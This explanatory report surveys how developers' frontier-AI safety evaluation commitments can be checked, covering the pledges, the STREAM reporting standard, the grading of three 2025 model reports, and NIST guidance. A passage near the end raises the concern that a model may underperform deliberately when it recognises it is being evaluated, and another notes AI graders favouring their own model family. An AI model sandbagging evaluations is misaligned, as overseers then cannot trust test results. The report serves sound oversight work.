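# Documents and evidence that show whether AI developers have kept their safety evaluation commitments

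## What developers have promised about evaluations, and what could prove it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Since 2023, the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have made evaluation commitments, which are promises to test them for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to act on the results. Most of these commitments began as voluntary pledges, and some now have the force of law. Outsiders checking whether a company has kept its commitments rely largely on documents, most of which the company wrote.

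### From a test score to a decision

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. One example is ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures from the research organisation FutureHouse. Testers score the model's answers and often compare the score with a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same test. The worry behind the test is that a model which matches trained biologists at finding the fault in a failed experiment might also be able to coach somebody with much less training.

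Small choices in how a test is run can change the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that OpenAI replaced ProtocolQA's multiple-choice format with open-ended questions when it tested its o3 model, to make the evaluation harder and more realistic. Small differences in prompt wording can also produce large differences in score, according to *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. If elicitation is poor, a capable model may get a low score.

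A safety framework is a developer's standing document that sets out which risks it tests for, which results trigger action and what action follows. The trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual if-then form: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer brings in stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", the company must have safeguards in place before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must halt further development until its safeguards meet a higher standard.

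An inconclusive test can also lead developers to act. According to the same report, several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. A compliance check therefore has to cover how a developer handled uncertain results as well as whether a score crossed the threshold.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

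In July 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and Inflection AI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration (Axios, *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*, 2023). Eight more companies followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails or what harm it can do. They also agreed to publish a report with every significant new public release. The report was to include the safety evaluations they had run, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as the companies could responsibly disclose them.

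The pledge covered only models more powerful overall than the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company releasing a model equal to GPT-4 would not have to produce a report. It also set no threshold, and no test result obliged a company to do anything. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

Developers based their published reports on an existing format, the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, had proposed that every released model come with a one-to-two-page record of its version, intended uses, test data and performance. They had in mind systems such as face detectors, which made the most errors on darker-skinned women, and they wanted results broken down by group. Their two worked examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. Today's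 model report, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards, is still often called a "model card" or "system card". The original template is poorly suited to this purpose. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, point out that it has no dedicated place for safety evaluations and does not require authors to link each claimed ability to a particular benchmark, set of prompts and scoring method.

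The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain what they would do if a model reached one and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

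Clause VII bears most on proof. The companies promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". A gap in a public document is therefore not in itself a breach, because the missing detail may have gone to a government. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their evaluations with national AI safety institutes. But the public cannot tell whether this happened in a given case unless one of the parties confirms it.

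Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that a company could make the promise easier to check by setting out its evaluation plan before training starts. The plan could state which teams inside and outside the company will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks, and which thresholds the company expects the model to approach. Anyone could then compare the plan with what the company later reports. Companies may object that competitors could use these details to work out when a product will arrive, and Belfield would weigh that risk against the public benefit for each item. The objection is much weaker if the plan goes only to a government.

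### What the company frameworks commit to

A promise to publish something is about the easiest kind to check. The first company framework dates from September 2023, and METR had counted twelve by December 2025. METR's list includes none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai, all of which had signed the commitments at Seoul.

The frameworks differ in what they promise. All twelve describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when or how often the company will run evaluations, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capability when it tests. METR found no such commitment in the other five (Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA), so a critic who thinks one of those companies did not test hard enough has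 little in writing to hold it to.

The wording of a commitment matters as much as its coverage. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy stated that the company "will commission a third-party review" of its procedural compliance roughly once a year. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation only if the company judges that a deployment warrants it, and only "when available and feasible". xAI's framework sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". A company could visibly break a promise worded like Anthropic's, but could hardly break one worded like xAI's. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, presumes its model safe if it scores below another company's model that testers have already found to be definitively under the threshold, so some of the evidence that G42 kept its commitment might be in someone else's report.

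*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. This is stricter than METR's count of which elements are present. Both compare only texts, so neither can establish whether a company followed its framework.

Developers also revise their frameworks. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since METR's comparison, and *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares the old and new wording. Anthropic dropped a promise to delete model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in certain security situations. It had announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments as a class, but had not named this one. The newer wording also makes any delay in development depend on whether the company believes it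 has a significant lead. Anyone checking a decision therefore needs the version of the framework that was in force on the day the company made the decision.

Parts of these promises have since become law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and issue a transparency report with each new frontier model. The EU AI Act sets safety duties that signatories of its Code of Practice meet partly by submitting a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU AI Office.

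There are still few outside checks on compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to how new most frameworks are, how little information is public and the lack of any standardised external audit.

### The documents that could serve as evidence

| Artifact | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The public, regulators | Which tests the developer promised, and what should follow from the results |
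| Model report, published with a model | The developer | Customers, researchers, the public | Which tests the developer says it ran, and the headline results |
| Single-evaluation report, an account of one test | The developer or an outside evaluator | Specialists, regulators | The method and result, in enough detail to criticise |
| Transcript, the full record of one test run | The testing software, automatically | Evaluators, reviewers with access | What the model received, answered and did |
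| Risk report, a periodic statement of the overall risk from a developer's models | The developer | The public, reviewers, regulators | How the developer reasoned from evidence to a judgement of risk |
| Safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Usually the developer | Decision-makers, reviewers | Which claims a decision rests on, and the evidence for each |
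| Attestation, a signed statement that something undisclosed was done or checked | A named party, ideally an outside one | The public, regulators | That someone accountable vouches for evidence others cannot see |
| Audit report, the findings of an independent examination | An auditor | The company's board, regulators, sometimes the public | Whether claims and conduct match a stated standard |

The developer writes most of these documents, and the outsiders who write the rest often depend on its cooperation. METR, for instance, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and evaluated models from several companies. It takes no payment for this work, but companies have given it access to their models. Audits of a whole company are the least settled item in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine the organisation as well as its models, and that they use a graded scale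 to state how much assurance their work gives.

### Four questions to put to any document

Four questions apply to every artifact in the table:

1. Did the developer run the evaluation it promised?
2. Did it test the right model?
3. Did it test well enough?
4. Did the result govern the decision?

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its framework to run a biology test on every frontier model before release and to add extra safeguards if the model scores above 70 percent. On launch day, the model report states that the developer ran the test, that the model scored 58 percent and that no extra safeguards were necessary. If the report is truthful, it establishes that the developer ran the evaluation, but little else.

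An evaluation report may name the product but not the version tested. The testers may have used a snapshot from March, which engineers then trained for another six weeks. Identifiers for both the tested snapshot and the released model would show whether they differ. The template Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2018 included a field for the version. Developers can also test a model with or without safeguards such as filters, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if a company reports only results with safeguards active, the model may look less dangerous than it would be once users find a way around them.

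Suppose the test had 100 questions, the model refused to answer 20, and the scoring software counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The model got 58 of the remaining 80 right, which is 72.5 percent and above the threshold. That figure is not a reliable measure of the model's ability either, because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. But anyone who read the transcripts would see the refusals and ask for another run on a version of the model that does not refuse.

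Whether a test result affected the release decision is the hardest question to settle from a published report. The company might have fixed the launch date months earlier, or its release committee might have voted before the score came in. Dated minutes, compared with the date of the result, would show the order of events. Even then, a favourable score proves little, because the company would have released the model whether or not the test mattered. An unfavourable score followed by a delay or a new safeguard is much better evidence that the test affected the decision.

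A longer model report would have helped with several of these points, but length and detail improve only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluation. A developer can describe a weak test in great detail or summarize months of careful work in one line. Medicine has a similar limitation. The CONSORT guidelines list what researchers should disclose about a clinical trial, but a trial can satisfy them and still be too small to detect a harm.

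Good reporting lets a specialist see the weakness if the report is honest. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated both the emissions data and the testing of its diesel cars. A checklist of disclosures offers little protection against that sort of conduct. Developers also can't always disclose everything, because published test questions can leak into the training data of later models and spoil the test, and some details of a biological evaluation could help an attacker. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and include that party's statement in the model report.

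## STREAM: a checklist for reporting a single evaluation

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 to list what a developer should report about a test so that an outsider can judge it. Version 1 covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as ProtocolQA. It has 28 criteria in six categories, a three-page template for developers to fill in, and a rubric for outsiders to grade the report.

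STREAM has eight authors. The lead author, Tegan McCaslin, was independent, and the others came from METR, the research organisation GovAI, Stanford and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that builds several of the tests developers use. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing reports of weapons-related tests, and took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and frontier AI companies. They wanted a company's safety team to be able to comply without much extra work, and many of the criteria need only a few sentences about things the testers already know.

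A developer earns credit only for what appears in the model report. If the scientists who built a benchmark published expert scores and the developer leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for a human baseline. This rule saves readers from searching through other papers, but it also means that a developer sometimes scores zero for leaving out information that is already public.

### What each category guards against

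The threat relevance criteria cover what a score is evidence of. To meet them, the developer names the kind of attacker it is worried about, the kind of weapon, and the ability the test measures. It also states which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those ranges before running the test. Without these details, a reader may find any low score reassuring. A low score on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a model could fail a very hard test and still greatly help a novice. In an invented example from the standard, science undergraduates score 60 percent on a troubleshooting test. A model that scores lower clearly lacks expert skill, while one that scores higher only needs further testing. The developer also includes a sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary.

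The longest category, test construction and grading, covers the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and who or what marked the answers. Without these details, readers may mistake a rough score for a precise one. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. On a test that short, each question is worth about three percentage points, and a score of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 33 to 67 percent. Marking can also distort a score. A rigid key may reject a correct answer given in different units, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI graders favoured models from their own family. A developer that uses an AI grader therefore has to name it and say whether anyone checked its marks against a human expert's.

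A model can score badly because it refused to answer or because the testers gave it poor tools. The elicitation criteria are meant to keep readers from mistaking such a score for inability. To meet them, the developer reports the model version, the active safeguards, the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. A model that solves a given problem 30 percent of the time will solve it at least once in five independent tries about 83 percent of the time.

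Refusals can have an even larger effect. In April 2026 SecureBio compared two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with other models. On a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions but outscored the newer GPT-5.5 version on the ones it answered. If SecureBio had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have scored below 10 percent. Neither score reliably measures its ability, so STREAM includes the extent of refusals in its checklist.

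Removing the safeguards is an imperfect remedy. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model card in which a model with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them, possibly because the extra training that stops a model refusing also harms its performance. They recommend testing both versions.

To report model performance under STREAM, the developer gives an average or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other testing conditions. These details are meant to keep readers from mistaking chance for progress or assuming that one convenient setup shows everything the model can do. In STREAM's invented example, a model averages 47.3 percent in its ordinary setup and reaches 63.7 percent with additional software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. Publishing only the lower score would be accurate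 but would give readers a poor idea of what a determined user could get out of the model. To earn full credit, the developer must say whether the report includes the most concerning score it obtained under any condition.

STREAM asks a developer that uses a human baseline to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, the time and resources they had, and how the developer motivated them. A model described as "better than human experts" may have beaten only a few people working outside their field, and such a weak baseline can make the model look more dangerous than it is. If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison. If a developer compares each model only with its predecessor, every step can look small while the absolute level of ability becomes worrying, a problem McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting."

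The last category, interpretation, comes closest to showing whether a result determined a decision. The developer states its conclusion about risk and how that conclusion affected what it did. It also states what results would have led to a higher risk rating and whether it registered those conditions with anyone beforehand. Without those conditions, a reader may assume that the scores led to the decision to release, even if no plausible score would have changed it.

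The same category covers how long the safety team had to consider the results, any notable disagreements, and how the model might improve over the next three to six months. In the standard's invented example, the team has two weeks to discuss the results, and three of its eight members disagree with the risk rating. Few companies would want to publish that disagreement, but outsiders could learn a lot from it about how close the decision was.

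### Minimum and full credit

Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. A developer gets half a point for supplying everything in the minimum part, and a full point for also supplying all or most of the full credit part. If anything in the minimum part is missing, the score is normally zero.

To meet the minimum for the criterion on model versions, a developer must state which tested version, if any, was identical to the released model, and whether the others had their full safeguards. If the developer tested only earlier versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how their abilities differed from those of the released model. A one-sentence description is enough, because there is no established way to measure the difference. For example, a developer that tested a six-week-old snapshot and said so could get half a point, but would have to describe what had probably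 changed since then to get the other half.

The template turns these demands into sentences with blanks. Its first part covers what many tests share, such as the threat models, the model versions, the usual elicitation methods and the overall conclusion. The developer fills in the second part separately for each test. Many of the sentences offer a choice, such as "was / was not", for stating whether the tested version was identical to the final one, whether the grading was blinded, and whether the developer registered its interpretation before it had the results. It is harder to leave out an awkward fact unnoticed on a form like this than in ordinary prose.

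McCaslin and colleagues consider a report to give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion in full. They still award half points to recognise good-faith efforts. All criteria carry the same weight, so a missing sample question lowers the score as much as a missing model version, though the missing version is usually far more serious. Anyone using a STREAM score as evidence should look at which criteria the developer missed as well as how many.

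### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025 Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* explains that they chose these three for being among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report for their flagship models, or too little about their biological tests for a comparison.

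For most tests, two of the three raters independently checked each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus if possible and in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. The Gemini report had only one initial rater because time was short, but all three discussed it in detail afterwards.

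They found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and that eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven. The 16 is not a grade that any company earned. The raters took the best treatment of each criterion from any test in any of the reports and called the result "Best Current Practice". Individual tests did much worse:

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
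|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 | 20 |
| o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Selected tests from LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test and a weapons-knowledge proxy test (its joint best results) | 5 | 19 |

The denominators in the table are the numbers of criteria that the raters treated as applicable to each test. They vary because some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives. Three apply only if people grade the answers and three only if an AI model does. Another three apply if there is a human baseline and two if there is not. At most 23 criteria can therefore apply to one test, which matches the total used for Best Current Practice. Fewer apply to a multiple-choice test, which needs no grader. Because the denominators differ, 11 out of 20 is a larger share of the applicable criteria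 than 11 out of 23.

Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. All three companies reported results from a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline. Its report came out last, so it could have copied the expert scores from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Those two reports gave the baseline but no confidence intervals, which the companies could have calculated from their own results.

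Google DeepMind left out a human baseline and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only a modest improvement. When the raters added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison needs care because the experts took that test in a harder format than Gemini did. The raters disclosed this mismatch, and STREAM has a criterion for such differences.

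Some of the seven unmet criteria matter more for a decision. None of the reports included a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for individual benchmarks. But a reader of Anthropic's report could not tell how many of those thresholds a model would have to cross, or in what combination, before the company raised its risk rating. The raters accept that companies may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole, but would still like each company to register an indicative set of results in advance, which it could later revise with an explanation.

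All three reports came out before STREAM did, and none of the companies had promised to meet its standard, so a low grade is not evidence that a company broke a promise. The grades describe the reports as they stood in the spring of 2025.

### How a test format hid an improvement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), built by SecureBio, measures practical laboratory knowledge. Its questions cover problems that come up in virology experiments, and some include images. OpenAI's o3 report used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. A reader would probably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

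SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives scores in this format of 35 percent for o1 and 44 percent for o3. OpenAI's results did not show this improvement, possibly because both models had reached the most that the easier format could measure.

Single-answer questions are easier to guess. With five options and one right answer, a blind guess succeeds one time in five. If any number of the five could be right, there are 31 possible answers, and a blind guess has about a 3 percent chance. Partial knowledge also helps more in the single-answer format, since a model that can eliminate three wrong options has only two left to choose between. OpenAI had used an early question set that differed slightly from the final one, so the two pairs of scores do not isolate the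 effect of the format.

The relevant STREAM item is 2(ii), on answer format and scoring. OpenAI met the minimum requirement by stating that it used single-answer multiple choice. For full credit, a developer that changes an outside group's recommended method must also say so and justify the change. If OpenAI had done this, readers would have known that a harder version existed and that two equal scores might reflect a ceiling.

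SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have flagged a departure from it. A different criterion, 4(iii), would have helped even without the recommendation. Under it, a developer states whether it also ran the test under substantially different conditions, including other versions of the test, and gives the results. The reader would then have learned either the second score or that OpenAI had not tried to get one. OpenAI was capable of this kind of disclosure, since it clearly explained its change to the format of ProtocolQA in the same report.

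It is less clear that the misreading would have affected a safety decision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper comparing developers' thresholds, reports that experts score about 22 percent on VCT. Both o1 and o3 scored well above that in the harder format, so both would have crossed a threshold set at expert level. The hidden improvement would matter more if a company justified keeping its old safeguards by saying the new model was no more capable than the last one.

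By April 2026, SecureBio had reported a score of 52.0 percent for the later of the two GPT-5.5 versions it tested, higher than that of any expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to beat all the experts. SecureBio's report is a good example of how to meet several STREAM criteria. It gives the number of questions (322), the number of runs (at least ten) and the dates of access. It also states that the model refused no questions on this test, that OpenAI had turned off its biological content filters, and that experts often answered only a subset of the questions.

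Even so, a careful reader could misunderstand the uncertainty in SecureBio's reported score of 52.0 percent plus or minus 0.3. A range that narrow can only reflect variation between repeated runs of the same questions. If the 322 questions are a sample of all possible virology questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of roughly two and a half to three percentage points. STREAM calls for "an appropriate measure" of uncertainty and leaves the choice to the evaluator, so a developer could satisfy the criterion with either number. The 0.3 is useful for comparing two models on this test, but it greatly overstates how precisely the test measures knowledge of virology in general.

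An outside evaluator also cannot fill in every line of the template. SecureBio knows which version it received, but only OpenAI can confirm whether OpenAI released that same version. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the evaluator complete the parts about the test and the developer complete the rest.

### Covering withheld details with an attestation

STREAM does not penalise a developer for withholding sensitive details, such as the jailbreaks that got past its filters, if the developer shares them with an independent party that provides an attestation. The developer must also confirm in the model report that it shared that specific information. The raters in the October 2025 comparison counted a withheld detail as reported if it met these conditions.

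An attestation would show the public whether a company had shared the details it withheld, which the Seoul commitments do not. How much more the public learns depends on the wording. Suppose a developer withholds its elicitation methods and a government institute writes that it "received information about the evaluation". That shows only that the institute was given something. The institute might instead write that two of its biologists read the prompts, the list of tools and a sample of transcripts for a named test on a named model version, and that they found the effort comparable to what a skilled attacker could manage. The public would then know who examined the prompts and what they concluded, even though it still couldn't see the prompts itself.

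STREAM specifies little about how detailed the statement must be. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the third party verify that elicitation followed best practice before attesting to it. Such a statement would help show whether the developer tested well enough, which most of STREAM's own criteria don't address.

The attesting party also needs to be free to say unwelcome things. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, recommends that developers have narrow rights to redact and no power to block publication. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Such a statement would be useful in any attestation, since readers mainly want to know whether the redacted text would change the answer. Some evaluators have started to commit to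 similar rules. SecureBio has published principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and it releases some of its assessments independently of the developers.

Some gaps in a report don't need an attestation. For example, a developer can black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question and still show how hard the question is. It can also publish one question from a private test with little risk that later models will train on the answers to the rest.

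### The limits of the standard

Because STREAM grades only the reporting, a developer can earn full marks with a benchmark on which every recent model scores 95 percent. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that the publicly described benchmarks in model reports saturate quickly, and that it is uncertain what high scores on them imply about real danger. An honest developer using such a benchmark would have to write that its test could neither rule the ability in nor rule it out, and a reader could then disregard the score. But graders using the rubric would not detect a developer's false claim that the test was informative.

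The rubric applies only to tests that appear in the report, which is a practical problem for anyone checking commitments. If a developer promised five evaluations, ran four and described those four perfectly, its grades would not be lower. The same is true if it ran all five and left out the one with the worst result, although it would then be ignoring a request to mention other important evidence behind its conclusion. To find the missing test, a reader has to compare the tests in the report with those promised in the safety framework.

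Version 1 also covers only benchmarks, which are often not the most important evidence. In the standard's model answer on interpretation, the "primary evidence" is a human uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without AI help. The rubric does not cover such studies, but McCaslin and her co-authors interviewed people who had run them and added provisional advice in an appendix. Many of the difficulties do not arise with benchmarks. For example, participants without AI access may use a chatbot at home, and someone who contaminates a shared laboratory hood can ruin another person's samples. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considers Anthropic's uplift trials with experts the most relevant evidence on biological risk, but notes that they are not standardised and that outsiders cannot replicate them.

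The same paper raises the concern, which has grown since 2025, that a model may underperform when it recognises that it is being evaluated. None of STREAM's criteria requires the developer to report whether it looked for this, so a report could describe the prompts, tools and safeguards in full and still omit the reason for a low score.

Scoring takes judgement too. McCaslin and colleagues checked consistency by having five people grade two model reports with a late draft, and then clarified the wording. The three raters in the later comparison, who had all helped write the standard, still found some subjectivity unavoidable and acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with their grades. The main text of their comparison gives no figure for how often the initial raters agreed, though STREAM asks developers to report this for human graders. Some criteria apply only "where applicable",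 and often only the developer knows whether they do. A gap of one or two criteria between companies is therefore weak evidence, but the finding that none of the three reports includes a sample question is much harder to dispute.

McCaslin and her co-authors expected to revise the standard and thought it would be fairly simple to extend it to cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. As of October 2026, there appears to be no second version and no published grading of a 2026 model report against the first version. In 2025 the raters had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, so their figures may well understate what the same companies disclose now.

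Other publications cover related topics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) addresses a design that many uplift studies use. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* examines how to determine whether safeguards work and finds no agreed method. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a broader proposal for presenting test results, cites STREAM. Governments have also begun to issue their own reporting guidance.

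## Government guidance on what an evaluation report should contain

Companies usually word their evaluation commitments in general terms, such as a promise to test a model thoroughly before release. An outsider can check such a promise only if someone has specified what a thorough test involves and what records it should produce. In 2026 government bodies began to do this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft practices for benchmark tests, an international network of government bodies published a guide for outside evaluators, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote a post on what evaluators should share. This advice is voluntary and could bind a developer only if the developer promised to follow it or a regulator adopted it.

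### NIST's draft practices

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the initial public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. As of October 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The Center evaluates frontier models in partnership with American AI companies. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

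The draft covers tests in which software or another AI model marks the answers to a fixed set of tasks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, lists the draft's main audience as technical staff at developers, companies that deploy models and outside evaluators. The practices apply to both language models and AI agents, which use tools to carry out a series of actions. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot answer every question about a model, and the Center expects to write separate guidelines for other types of evaluation.

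An evaluator following the NIST AI 800-2 draft defines an objective and chooses benchmarks that suit it, then designs, runs and debugs the test, and finally analyses and reports the results. The reporting practices matter most to anyone checking a commitment. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from Princeton University researchers, discusses each of them. Evaluators should quantify statistical uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft also includes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

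Guidance makes a vague duty checkable by recommending specifics such as item-level results. Readers can't tell from a single percentage whether a developer reported its results honestly. With a result for every item, they can recount the total, see whether refusals counted as failures, and compare two models question by question.

The Center also has a report template. The Canadian institute links to it as an example of a tool it expects evaluators to use more often, and adds that such templates must stay flexible. The template is separate from NIST AI 300-1, another NIST draft, with forms for documenting whole datasets and models.

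### What commenters wanted NIST to change

The Princeton researchers argued that accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether a system is dependable. They had evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Two agents can both succeed 70 percent of the time even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement.

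The difference between an agent that always fails on the same tasks and one that fails unpredictably matters to businesses that need reliable agents, but it also matters in a test of dangerous abilities. If an attacker can try each task three times, an agent that always fails on the same 30 percent of tasks still solves only 70 percent of them. An erratic agent with a 70 percent chance of success on every attempt solves about 97 percent of the tasks at least once.

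The Princeton letter also gives a practical reason to release transcripts. The researchers had an AI system check records from a customer-service benchmark against rules they had set in advance, such as charging the correct amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, but this was not visible in the final accuracy scores. The researchers therefore asked NIST to treat releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for judging an agent's safety and compliance, as well as an aid to reproducing results.

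The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) tried out the draft by testing whether language models that recommend homes steer buyers by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, reports that people checking the raw data found invented facts and broken prompts that automated scoring had missed. The groups asked for explicit tests for discrimination, stricter standards in fields such as housing and healthcare, and monitoring after deployment. They also wanted NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm. Without that recommendation, an organisation could follow the advice on testing, discover that its system discriminates, and deploy it anyway.

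The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that test results are increasingly used for regulatory compliance, insurance and certification, and asked NIST to address evaluations done for certification. The Center had said that it did not plan to publish the feedback, and none of these comments appears to have received a public response. Nobody outside NIST can tell which comments changed the text until a final version comes out.

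### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 the Network published the practices they had agreed on and the questions they had left open (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). A fuller guide, the Network's *Best Practice*, followed in July. It builds on the NIST draft but addresses third-party evaluators, who often have less money and less access than a developer.

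The guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability, with multiple-choice or open-ended answers. It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also leaves out red-teaming, human uplift studies, assessments that need expert judgement, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the special problems of testing agents. An evaluator could use the guide to show that a quiz about computer security was sound, but would need other advice to test an agent that tries to break into a computer network. For agents, the Network points to the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR.

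Within that scope, the guide is specific about records. These are the ones most useful for checking a developer's claims:

| Record | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and the provider that served it | Whether the tested model matches the released one, and whether the provider ran it in a weakened form |
| Commit hash, an identifier for the exact state of the test code | Which version of the test produced the score |
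| Prompts, sampling settings and reasoning effort | Whether the tester gave the model a fair chance, and how to repeat the test |
| Whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them | Whether refusals could explain a low score |
| Logs of the model's answers and of the AI grader's marking | What the model did, and whether the grader marked it sensibly |
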